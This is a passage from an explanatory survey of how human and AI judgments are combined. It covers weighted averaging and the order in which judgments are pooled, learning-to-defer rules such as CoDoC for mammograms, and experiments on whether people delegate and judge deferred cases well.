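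The two trees give identical results if p = 0 (which ignores the expert), if q = 1 (which ignores the AI), or if the expert and the AI agree on every case. They can also perform equally well with different results, because squared loss depends only on the distance from the truth. If the house were worth 9.875, halfway between the two results, both trees would be off by 0.625. The AI-last tree is better for any true value below 9.875, and the expert-last tree is better for any value above it.

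Over many cases, let mᵢ be the midpoint between the two results on case i. Then

```
total squared error of L − total squared error of R = 2p(1 − q) Σᵢ (aᵢ − eᵢ)(mᵢ − yᵢ)
```

Neither tree is better in general. They tie when the sum on the right is zero. The AI-last tree is better when the sum is negative, which happens when moving slightly from the midpoints toward the AI's figures and away from the expert's would reduce the total error.

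Some rules give the same result whichever judgments are combined first. If every step returns the higher of two figures, the output is always the highest of the three. Ferrario proves that averaging with the same weight at every step has this property only if the weight is 0 or 1, in which case each step simply returns one of its two figures unchanged.

### Changing the weights instead of the tree

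An office that uses the expert-last tree can still get 9.25, but it has to change the local weights. It gives the assistant 1/3 and the AI 2/3 at the first step, then gives the expert 1/4 instead of 1/2 at the final step. The final weights are then 1/4 for the expert, 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 for the assistant and 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 for the AI, the same as in the AI-last tree with local weights of 1/2 and 1/2.

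The general formula covers any change from ((A, B), C) to (A, (B, C)). Suppose the original tree gives A a weight of γ against B, and gives the pair a weight of δ against C. The new tree needs

```
weight on A against (B, C)  =  γδ
weight on B against C       =  δ(1 − γ) / (1 − γδ)
```

A's final weight in the original tree is γδ. In the new tree A enters last, so its weight at that step must be γδ. This leaves 1 − γδ for B and C together, of which δ(1 − γ) must go to B. A, B and C can each be a single member or a whole branch of a larger tree, and the weights elsewhere don't change. Both trees give the same output on every case, so they have the same loss under any loss function.

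Ferrario also proves that every tree can produce any set of positive final weights that add up to 1, and that only one set of branch weights in each tree will produce it. At each step, a branch's weight is the total final weight of its members divided by the total for everyone involved in that step. If an office wants the final weights to be 50% for the expert, 30% for the assistant and 20% for the AI, the AI-last tree first gives 5/8 to the expert and 3/8 to the assistant, then 4/5 to the two people together and 1/5 to the AI. The expert-last tree first gives 3/5 to the assistant and 2/5 to the AI, then 1/2 to that pair and 1/2 to the expert.

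An office that can set its own weights therefore gains no accuracy by combining judgments in one order rather than another. The same algebra works for logit pooling, with log odds in place of the figures.

The reweighting formula is much older than research on AI. *Convex Spaces I* (Fritz, 2009) calls it "deformed parametric associativity" and lists it as one of the laws that define weighted averaging in the abstract. Fritz traces the general idea to work by Stone in 1949 and adds that mathematicians have rediscovered it many times. Ferrario's new contribution is to apply the formula to workflows.

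One of the five trees for (user, AI, AI, user) combines the two user-AI pairs in parallel. Two others pool the AI systems first and then add the users one after the other, in either order. The remaining two are chains that start with one user and the neighboring AI, then add the other AI and finally the other user. With equal weights at every step, the AI systems together hold half the final weight in the parallel pairs, three eighths in the chains and a quarter when they are pooled first. A designer can turn one chain into the other by regrouping three neighboring branches at a time, using either a route with two moves or one with three. Ferrario shows that applying the reweighting formula at every move leads to the same local weights by both routes. They have to agree here because only one set of local weights in a given tree produces a particular set of final weights. If the first chain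 has equal weights, both routes end with local weights of 1/8, 1/7 and 1/3. Mathematicians call this agreement the pentagon identity because the five trees and the five moves between them form a pentagon.

### Simulated house prices

Ferrario illustrates these results with California housing data. Each case is a district, and the true value is its median house price. The AI is a random forest, a standard machine-learning model. Its typical error (root mean squared error) on the 5,160 test districts is about $51,000.

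The human predictions are synthetic. Ferrario creates them by shifting the AI's predictions by a chosen amount at a chosen angle to the AI's errors, which is possible only because the true prices are available. At 0° the shift makes every error larger, at 90° it is unrelated to the errors, and at 180° it runs directly against them. The two-member simulation has five settings, and the formulas above give the best blend for each:

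| Angle | Size of shift relative to the AI's errors | Best weight on the person | Squared error left, as a share of the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 135° | 0.5 | 1 | 54% |
| 135° | 2.5 | 0.28 | 50% |
| 180° | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0% |

Only the blends in the last two rows beat both members, and they also beat the case-by-case benchmark. In the middle row, the person corrects the AI but not by enough, so the person's own predictions are better than any blend.

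In the three-member simulation, the expert's error is always −0.75 times the AI's. If the AI overprices a district by $40,000, the expert underprices it by $30,000. Ferrario adds four different assistants in turn and compares the two trees over a grid of local weights. Each tree is better in some regions of the grid, and the regions shift with the assistant. With equal weights at every step, the settings imply these typical errors:

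| Assistant's shift from the AI's predictions | Assistant alone | AI last | Expert last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, mostly against the AI's errors | $28,400 | $22,800 | $2,200 |
| Large, mostly against them | $33,500 | $12,600 | $13,300 |
| Small, mostly in the same direction | $75,500 | $34,800 | $12,600 |
| Large, mostly in the same direction | $125,700 | $47,100 | $25,200 |

The expert-last tree does much better in three of the four rows, mainly because this expert's errors offset the AI's so well. A weight of 4/7 on the expert and 3/7 on the AI would cancel their errors exactly in all 5,160 districts, making the assistant unnecessary. The simulations confirm that the geometry works as described, but they provide no evidence about how often real people's errors offset an AI's.

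The errors of Ferrario's expert and AI have a correlation of −1, but Byun and Wilder (2026) found positive correlations in real forecasts. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, they compared people's forecasts with those of the language models GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions, and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science survey experiments. They also tried prompts that told the model to correct for human errors, argue against the obvious answer or work from different information. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative.

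### When predictions change along the way

Ferrario's model assumes that nobody changes their prediction after seeing another's. If someone does, the usual reweighting may not undo the effect of changing the tree. Suppose the assistant would have said 11 but sees the AI's 7 first and says 9. With weights of 1/4 and 1/3, the expert-last tree should reproduce 9.25 but gives 8.75. The AI's prediction counts twice, once directly and once through the assistant, so its share of the result is 5/8 rather than 1/2.

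An office that knew the assistant always moved halfway toward the AI could correct for this by raising the weight on the assistant's revised figure from 1/3 to 2/3, and the result would be 9.25 again. But people may move by different amounts on different cases, and the amount can depend on what is on the screen.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, had 421 people price houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with an AI's prediction in view. With one of the AI models, revising their estimates reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points if they saw only the predictions. The reduction was 6.94 points if they saw the same predictions along with how each feature of the house had affected them, with highlights where the model had information that people tend to miss.

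The day route in Poitiers also breaks this assumption, because both radiologists see the program's result. The inventory experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) breaks it too. An optimization algorithm makes a recommendation, a language model works from it, and a person makes the final decision. The language model and the person both start from earlier output, so neither makes an independent prediction for a tree to combine. The full chain still appears to have worked well, with an average score of 0.534, about 10% above the better of two shorter chains, one without the person and one without the language model.

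Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, point out that many theoretical models assume that people's answers don't depend on how the AI's advice is presented. In their model, the designer chooses whether to ask the person, what to show them, and how to combine the answers. The method learns from past records how people respond, so those records must contain enough examples of every display the designer might choose.

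### When nobody knows the weights

The formula for the best weight requires the true values, so it can be used only in hindsight. For new cases, someone has to estimate the weights from past cases, and errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy by more than the better weights improve it. Forecasters have long observed that elaborate weights generally do no better than a plain average, which they call the *forecast combination puzzle*. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, describes estimation error as a leading explanation. This explanation works only if the potential gain from the best weights is small, and the review cites evidence that it often is. According to *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), the usual statistical tests are also poor at distinguishing between two weightings of the same forecasts.

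The puzzle persists with newer methods. In *The Simulacrum* (2026), a neural network trained to combine two forecasting methods beat a plain average of similar networks for each method in only about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset.

An office without good records might therefore prefer equal final weights. With three members, a simple average at each step doesn't produce them. In the AI-last tree, the two people's combined judgment needs a weight of 2/3 at the final step, and in the expert-last tree, the expert's judgment needs a weight of 1/3. For the house in the example, equal final weights give (12 + 11 + 7)/3 = 10, which happens to be the correct value.

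Learned weights can work well when there are many past cases. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), one group of nine language models answered the same 1,557 questions, and the researchers kept about half of them for testing. With learned linear weights, 27 of 28 pairs of weaker models did at least as well as the best single model. The paper presents this group as an example of success, so the result is weak evidence of how often the method works. The forecasts were also probabilities rather than quantities such as prices.

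Byun and Wilder study a decision-maker who knows their own accuracy and how the AI's predictions relate to their own, but not how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth. If the decision-maker knew that too, any new information in the AI's predictions would be useful. Without that knowledge, it is harder to find a rule that is guaranteed to beat the person alone:

- If the two sets of errors have zero or negative correlation, and the AI's predictions follow the truth at least to some minimum degree, a small weight on the AI's new information is certain to reduce the expected squared error.
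- If the correlation is positive, the guarantee requires a better AI or a less accurate person, in proportion to the errors they share.

The cautious rule brought no improvement on ForecastBench. In the survey experiments, it reduced squared error by just under 3% compared with the best prediction from the human forecasts alone.

When a person combines the judgments, nobody sets the weights, and researchers can only infer them afterwards. The senior radiologist in Poitiers who opens a night scan doesn't assign one number to the resident's draft and another to the program's result. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made a forecast, saw recommendations from an "enterprise AI" and a "personal AI", and then made a final forecast. The fitted weights were 0.35 on their own initial forecast, 0.37 on the enterprise AI and 0.28 on the personal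 AI. Any order of combining the three can produce those weights, so they don't show which recommendation people took into account first.

### When some predictions are missing

A weighted average also needs a prediction from every member on every case. Deferral leaves some predictions missing, as at the Postal Service. So does referral on disagreement, as in the GRE scheme, where only some essays get a second human mark.

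Missing predictions also make the weights harder to estimate. If an office sends people only the houses that are difficult for its AI, the resulting records will cover only the houses where the AI performs worst. A weight that suits those houses may give people's judgments too much influence on the rest.

Even experiments rarely provide a full set of predictions from one person. In the study by Guo and colleagues, each participant priced 12 of the 733 houses, so "the person" in the formula would have to be a composite of several hundred people, who may differ in skill and in how closely they follow the AI.

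Gao and colleagues used data from that line of research to simulate a workflow that uses human input selectively. For each house, the workflow starts with a person's initial estimate and two AI predictions, and it can add a revised estimate made after the person sees one of the predictions. The best fixed policy was always to use the same AI's prediction, which gave an average error of 13.4%. Choosing separately for each house reduced this to 10.5%, with revisions used in only 2.78% of cases even when they carried no penalty. When the penalty for a revision was as high as 10 percentage points of error, no revisions were used and the error was still only 10.6%, so nearly all of the improvement came from choosing the right existing figure for each house. The initial estimates were real, but the revisions came from a simulator fitted to people's past behavior.

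## When should an AI system pass a case to a person?

A deferral rule settles, case by case, whether the AI system's answer stands or a person takes over. Consider a hospital whose AI is better at clear scans and whose radiologist is better at blurred ones:

| Who reads the scans | Accuracy on clear scans (70% of cases) | Accuracy on blurred scans (30%) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95% | 60% | 84.5% |
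| Radiologist alone | 90% | 85% | 88.5% |
| AI reads clear scans, radiologist reads blurred ones | 95% | 85% | 92% |

The workflow is more accurate than either of its members alone, and the radiologist reads fewer than a third of the scans. But the 92% figure depends on the radiologist reading a referred scan as accurately as any other. If accuracy on the blurred scans fell from 85% to below about 73%, the workflow would be less accurate than a radiologist who read everything in the usual way.

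### The ideal rule

Scans don't arrive labeled "clear" or "blurred", so the rule has to work from whatever the AI can see of the case, which researchers write as x. The *classifier* gives each possible answer a probability, and its top probability is its chance of being right. The *deferral rule* (also called a rejector) compares this with the expert's chance of being right on the same case:

```
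defer if   P(expert is right | x)  ≥  highest P(answer | x)
```

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that this rule makes the fewest errors possible when the probabilities are correct. Every case goes to one party or the other, so the total is lowest when each case goes to the party less likely to make an error. The rule still falls short of perfect selection because it sends every blurred scan to the radiologist, including the ones that only the AI would have got right.

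The rule can't directly use information that only the expert has, but the expert's record on similar cases will reflect it.

If the expert's time has a price, the AI should defer only when the expert's advantage is large enough to cover it. On blurred scans the radiologist's advantage is 25 percentage points, or 0.25 of an error per scan. Deferral is therefore still worthwhile if a reading costs as much as 0.1 of an error, but at 0.3 the AI should keep even the blurred scans.

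An older approach is to defer whenever the model is unsure. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces it to Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers. In its basic form, abstaining carries a fixed penalty c, and the model answers only if its confidence is at least 1 − c. This in effect assumes that the expert is equally good on every case.

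Deferring when unsure works in the hospital example because the AI is weak exactly where the radiologist is stronger. It would fail on badly damaged scans that the AI reads correctly 60% of the time and the radiologist 50%, because the AI would be unsure and pass them to someone less accurate. It would also fail on a rare condition where the AI is right 90% of the time and a specialist 99%, because the AI would be confident enough to keep those cases. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, give the example of a self-driving car on a winding road. Under the older approach, the car hands over control when its confidence drops, whereas under learning to defer it does so only if the human is likely to drive better.

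### Training the classifier and the rule together

The number to minimize is the error rate of the whole workflow. If h(x) is the classifier's answer, m the expert's answer and y the truth, each case adds to the *joint loss* as follows:

```
if the AI keeps the case:      1 if h(x) ≠ y, otherwise 0
if the AI defers the case:     1 if m ≠ y,    otherwise 0
```

The average over all cases is the joint loss, which is 8% in the hospital example. Computing it for every possible rule requires past cases that include both the correct answer and the expert's answer.

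A developer could train the classifier first, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and then compare the two confidence scores. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can go wrong with a simple classifier. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, and the expert is always right on the larger one. The classifier can only separate answers with a straight line, and no single line works for both groups. If the developer first trains the classifier on all the cases, it will probably fit neither group. Joint training can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the classifier well to the smaller one. Mozannar and Sontag expect joint training to help most when data are scarce or the model is limited.

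The joint loss is very hard to minimize directly. Training a neural network means making many small adjustments that each reduce the loss a little. But a small adjustment usually changes no decisions, so the number of errors stays the same and can't be used to choose the direction of the adjustment.

Researchers therefore train on a *surrogate loss*, a smooth substitute for the error count. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimizing it leads to the ideal classifier and deferral rule, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any function. Mozannar and Sontag found the first consistent surrogate for deferral with more than two possible answers. They treat "defer" as one more answer, so a network that chooses between "bleeding" and "no bleeding" gets a third output. A standard function called softmax turns the three outputs into shares that add up to 1, and the loss is

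```
−log(share of the true answer)  −  log(share of "defer"), if the expert was right
```

In effect, each training case casts one vote for its true answer and a second vote for "defer" if the expert got it right. Take 100 blurred scans on which the AI's best estimate is a 60% chance of bleeding. They cast 60 votes for "bleeding", 40 for "no bleeding" and 85 for "defer", or 185 in all. A perfectly trained network reproduces these proportions:

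| Type of scan | Share of "bleeding" | Share of "no bleeding" | Share of "defer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (AI 95% sure of bleeding, radiologist right 90% of the time) | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Blurred (AI 60% sure of bleeding, radiologist right 85% of the time) | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.46 |

The largest share wins, so the AI answers on the clear scan and defers on the blurred one, just as the ideal rule would.

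Verma and Nalisnick found a flaw in this method. Dividing the share of "defer" by one minus that share should give the expert's chance of being right. For the blurred scan, this is 0.46/0.54, or 85%. But training is never perfect, and nothing keeps the share of "defer" below a half. A share of 0.6 would imply a 150% chance. In a test on ten kinds of picture with a simulated expert, 39.4% of the estimates exceeded 100%. Even with these capped at 100%, the estimates had an average calibration error of 7.58 percentage points. The AI may still defer the right cases, but these estimates are too unreliable for judging how risky a referral is.

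Their alternative, the *one-vs-all* loss, trains a separate yes-or-no output for each answer and another for whether the expert will be right. Each output is a probability between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the others. This loss is also consistent. It reduced the calibration error to 3.01 points in the same test, and its accuracy was comparable or better on tasks such as classifying galaxies and diagnosing skin lesions. The drawback is that the probabilities of the possible answers no longer have to add up to 1.

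According to Mao, later work produced a modified softmax that gives valid probabilities. It also showed that consistency is a weaker guarantee than it seems. With a limited family of models, training on either the 2020 or the 2022 loss can miss an error-free combination of classifier and rule, even when the family contains one.

### Adding a rule to a finished model

A hospital that buys an AI system usually can't retrain it. Mao's thesis covers this case with a two-stage method. The developer trains the classifier in the ordinary way, then fits a deferral rule to it. The "expert" can also be an AI model, so a small language model can pass difficult questions to a larger one that costs more to run.

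CoDoC, the clinical system mentioned earlier, does this for medical images. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes its design for "locked" models, which hospitals can't change because of regulation or commercial secrecy. For each past case, CoDoC needs only the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. It uses these to estimate whether clinicians or the AI would do better at each score. The hospital chooses how to weigh missed disease against false alarms, and CoDoC defers to clinicians at the scores where they do better by that weighting.

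Past data often contain so few cases of disease that many cut-offs fit them equally well. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighboring scores, which singles out one set of cut-offs. Smoothing improved results when there were fewer than about 1,000 past cases to learn from. With large datasets, searching for the best cut-offs without smoothing worked almost as well.

The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centers. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the workflow catches, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears:

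| Workflow | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

The sensitivities look low partly because the study counted every cancer found within 39 months of the mammogram. CoDoC with two readers did slightly better than standard double reading with a third of the work. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false alarms, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%. CoDoC with one reader saved far more work, but its sensitivity was about three points lower than double reading's. These rows show CoDoC at settings chosen to reduce false alarms, and at other settings it caught more cancers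 instead.

In a second test, on American mammograms with a different company's AI, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and cut human readings by 53%. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one missed cancer would change the sensitivity by more than three points.

Deferral did not always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that pick out chest X-rays suggestive of tuberculosis, using images from nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. It improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of the systems, but required a human reading for roughly one in every three or four people. It did not improve the two most accurate systems. To find out whether a better rule would have worked, the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten separate ranges of scores and fit them directly to the test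 answers. Even then, there was almost no improvement. The radiologists may still have been right on some X-rays that these systems got wrong, but the confidence score couldn't be used to identify them.

A confidence score also contains little information about who the patient is. Among women over 70, the mammography AI was clearly worse than the reader at avoiding false alarms. CoDoC deferred more often for these women and made up much of the difference, but it did not outperform the reader. It did work for new staff, improving sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader whose decisions it had not learned from.

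*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) applies the same approach to staging liver fibrosis, or scarring, on CT scans, using a system inspired by CoDoC. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at early fibrosis, so a deferral rule could draw on the strengths of both. The system reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%.

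All of CoDoC's results come from simulations. The researchers took decisions that clinicians had already made and calculated what would have happened if only some of them had been used. No clinician received a deferred case, so the study could not show whether people read a case differently when it has been deferred to them.

### Choosing whom to ask and what to tell them

When several experts are available, the AI has to choose whom to ask as well as whether to ask. The ideal rule picks the expert most likely to be right on the case, unless the AI is more likely to be right itself. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extend both surrogate losses to this situation.

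The flaw in the softmax version gets worse with more experts, because each expert's estimated accuracy depends on everyone's shares. If two radiologists are each right 75% of the time, each should have a "defer" share of 0.3, and dividing 0.3 by the remaining 0.4 gives 75%. If training wrongly gives the second radiologist 0.4, the remainder shrinks to 0.3 and the first radiologist's estimated accuracy rises to 100%, even though the first radiologist's share was correct. The one-vs-all version keeps the estimates separate, though Verma and colleagues found trade-offs between the two versions in practice. They also developed a way to choose a small group of experts for cases where asking several people costs little more than asking one.

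An expert's accuracy may also depend on the information that comes with the case. A fraud investigator might do much better with a customer's transaction history, while a colleague might hardly need it. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that choose both the expert and a source of information to buy for that expert. The ideal rule first finds the best source for each expert, which may be no source at all, and then compares the experts as if each had their best source.

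They show that an obvious way of training such a system can pick the wrong expert. Suppose the expected costs, including errors and fees, are as follows:

| | Without the extra source | With the extra source | Lowest cost | Cost according to the flawed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Expert 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The system should ask expert 1 and buy nothing. The flawed loss multiplies a term for the choice of expert by a term for the choice of source. With one common smooth loss, it ranks experts by twice the square root of the product of their two costs. The 0.90 therefore counts against expert 1, even though nobody would buy that source for expert 1.

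Their own method also addresses the expense of collecting training data. Buying every source for every past case may cost too much, but the developer can always record how one reference expert did without extra information. The method estimates how often each option fails when the reference expert is right and when the expert is wrong, then averages the two rates, weighted by how often each situation occurs. If an option fails on 10% of the cases the expert gets right and 60% of the cases the expert gets wrong, and the expert is wrong on 20% of cases, the option's overall error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. On two datasets with complete training data, the method had the lowest average loss at every fee the researchers tried.

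Sometimes it is better for an AI system to ask a person for information than to hand over the decision. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, imagine four equally likely diagnoses that depend on two facts. The AI knows one fact from the patient's vital signs, and the doctor knows the other from the patient's history. Each fact narrows the four diagnoses to two, so the AI and the doctor must each guess between two and are each right half the time. No deferral rule can therefore do better than 50%. A model that asks the doctor for the missing fact and combines it with its own is always right. Pugnana and colleagues call this *learning to ask*. Deferral is the special case in which the system can ask only for the expert's answer and must use it unchanged.

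Even a bare answer can be more useful after a correction. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, give the example of a weather model that follows daily changes well but always forecasts too high. A system with an ordinary deferral rule would stop consulting the model because its errors are large, although subtracting the usual excess would make its forecasts valuable. Their method learns the correction and the decision to consult at the same time. This is difficult because an expert can look bad early on while the correction is still poor, and once the system stops consulting that expert, it gets no more data to improve the correction. On four test datasets, the method had lower total costs than seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged. Because such a method corrects answers as well as choosing among them, it could even do better than always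 choosing the best uncorrected answer.

### Tired experts and full queues

The rules so far treat the expert's accuracy as fixed. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists in which specificity on mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. To account for such changes, the ideal rule only needs to use the expert's chance of being right at that time of day. The AI should then keep more cases when the expert is tired and pass on more after a break.

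Mou and colleagues built two versions. One has a separate deferral output for each position in the sequence of cases. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from case to case, including whether the expert was right on recent referrals. They tested both on pictures of everyday objects, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the records of three real people. The standard method was 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% accurate with the three simulated experts, and the new versions added about 3.4, 2.1 and 0.9 percentage points. When the researchers replayed the three people's real answers, the recurrent version's gains were similar, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

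Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern over time. Withholding all feedback about recent referrals lowered the recurrent version's performance by at most 0.36 points, so a hospital might get much of the benefit from a rule based on the time of day. Feedback matters more on unusual days, but the AI gets it only on cases it refers. If it stops referring cases to a tired radiologist, it gets no feedback to show that the radiologist has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally referring a case to check. They also warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers. They have not tested the method with working clinicians, and in their chest X-ray simulation they exaggerated the radiologists' fatigue to make the methods easier to compare.

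Staff may also lack time for all the cases the ideal rule would send them. Pugnana and colleagues prove that, under a fixed budget, the system should request help on the cases where help is expected to bring the largest improvement. In the hospital example, suppose the radiologist can read only 20% of all scans. The AI must then handle a third of the blurred ones, and overall accuracy falls from 92% to 89.5%. If the radiologist can read less than 16% of all scans, the workflow does worse than a radiologist with time to read everything.

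A budget treats all hours alike, but queues grow and shrink. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that either answers a question itself or puts it in a queue for human experts. Each referral costs the experts' time and also delays the questions behind it. If M is the total expected cost of one more referral and E is the cost of a wrong answer, the best policy is

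```
defer if   P(the model's answer is right)  <  1 − M/E
```

Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 10. When the queue is short and a referral counts as a loss of 2, the system refers every case where its answer has less than an 80% chance of being right. When the queue is long and a referral counts as a loss of 5, the cut-off drops to 50%. Users therefore get a larger number of doubtful answers at the busiest times, even though the policy minimizes total loss.

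The system also has to learn how reliable the model is, but only expert reviews show whether an answer was right. If it relies on the model too early, it stops referring questions and gets no reviews that would reveal the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by having the system assume the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far, so it refers more questions at first and fewer as reviews accumulate. In tests on mathematical and medical questions, taking the queue into account made a large difference when experts were slow and none when they could clear each question before the next one arrived. Their analysis assumes that experts are always right, so it doesn't cover fatigue or ordinary human error.

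### How people judge deferred cases

Almost all this research takes the expert's accuracy from cases that the expert judged without deferral. Two experiments tested whether people judge deferred cases the same way.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used pictures from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to say whether a picture contained an animal, which could be far away or camouflaged. On past data, volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the AI 97.2%. The researchers chose a rule that passed to a person the 1% of pictures whose scores fell in an uncertain range.

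Participants then judged 80 deferred pictures. With each picture, they saw a message that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, both or neither. They were most accurate when they saw the message but not the prediction. One possible reason is that they took the message as a sign that the picture was difficult and looked more carefully. Hiding the prediction helped partly because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of pictures that the AI got right and wrong, so its predictions were no better than coin tosses. A deferred prediction that is right 60% of the time, as on the blurred scans, might do less harm.

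The results were less encouraging in medicine. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat patients described in written cases. All the patients had acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of the three. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system replaced the predictions likely to do harm with the message "the model defers to you", so a clinician might see predictions for two of the diseases and a deferral on the third.

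When the AI's predictions were likely to be wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI, but only 50% of the time when they saw the predictions. Deferral restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians who saw the deferral message were significantly more likely to leave a patient's disease untreated than they were without AI. The effect was greatest among those who had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in acute respiratory failure, missing a needed treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

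Some clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the disease was unlikely, even though everyone in that group first had to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may also have influenced the comparison. On the other hand, the deferral rule was unrealistically good because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. It hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions it hid were right.

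The two experiments don't establish which message works best, because they differ in many ways, including the participants' training and whether they could see other predictions for the same case. They do show that a rule that was ideal for an expert's earlier accuracy can be wrong once that accuracy changes. A hospital could update its estimates using the cases clinicians receive after the system goes into use, along with a random sample of the cases the AI would otherwise keep.

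## What if a person, or a disagreement, decides who handles the case next?

When people choose which cases to delegate, keeping the ones they would get right and handing over the rest works with almost any AI system. Handing over a case they would have got wrong can't make the result worse, however bad the AI is. But experiments suggest that people often don't know which cases they would get wrong. Referral on disagreement avoids this problem, because a disputed case goes to a second person even if the first was sure.

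### Do people hand over the right cases?

In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested delegation with 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals. Participants picked one of ten labels for each photograph and earned five cents per correct answer. One group of 154 people could delegate any photograph to an image classifier. They knew its overall accuracy but never saw its answers, and they earned the same five cents when it was right. Another 149 people worked without it. The researchers also tried the reverse, with the classifier handing people every photograph where its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

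| Who labels the photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People, who can delegate to the classifier | 74.0% |
| Classifier alone | 77.0% |
| Classifier, which can defer to people | 87.0% |
| Whichever of the two is right (perfect selection) | 89.9% |

Letting people delegate helped so little that the gain could have been due to chance, and on average they would have done better to delegate everything. When the classifier chose which photographs to pass on, only 3 of 146 pairings did worse than the classifier alone. The researchers calculated that result afterwards, from the answers of people who had labeled all 100 photographs without knowing which ones they would be passed. Like CoDoC's results, it depends on the assumption that people treat a deferred case like any other.

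The classifier could correct many errors for the people who delegated. People working alone got about 28 of every 100 photographs wrong, and the classifier got 18 of those right.

In a second experiment, 453 people could delegate and also rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. The researchers advised one group to delegate unless their certainty was 4. For another group, the software applied that rule automatically.

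| Condition | Photographs delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule applied automatically | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Delegation more than doubled, but accuracy only matched the classifier's. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lack *metaknowledge*, the ability to judge what they know. Among the 59 easier photographs, participants were less certain about the harder ones and delegated them more often. Among the 41 that fewer than 70% of people could label, neither certainty nor delegation was clearly related to difficulty. People still had some sense of their own errors. In the free-choice group, the answers they kept were right 43% of the time when they were least certain and 87% when they were most certain.

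Fügener and colleagues rule out reluctance to use the AI as the explanation, because people followed the rule once they knew it. Their third experiment makes that less clear. One group saw the correct answer and the classifier's answer after every photograph, but this feedback barely changed accuracy or delegation. With or without it, about half the participants delegated at most one photograph in a hundred. Their average accuracy was around 54%, and delegating everything would have given them 77%. They may have overrated themselves in general or paid little attention, but misjudging individual photographs can't explain so little delegation.

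A fourth experiment used low-resolution photographs, which cut the classifier's accuracy to 54%. People alone were 48% accurate. A workflow in which the classifier deferred to people still reached about 63% with the best cut-off.

### What helps people delegate better?

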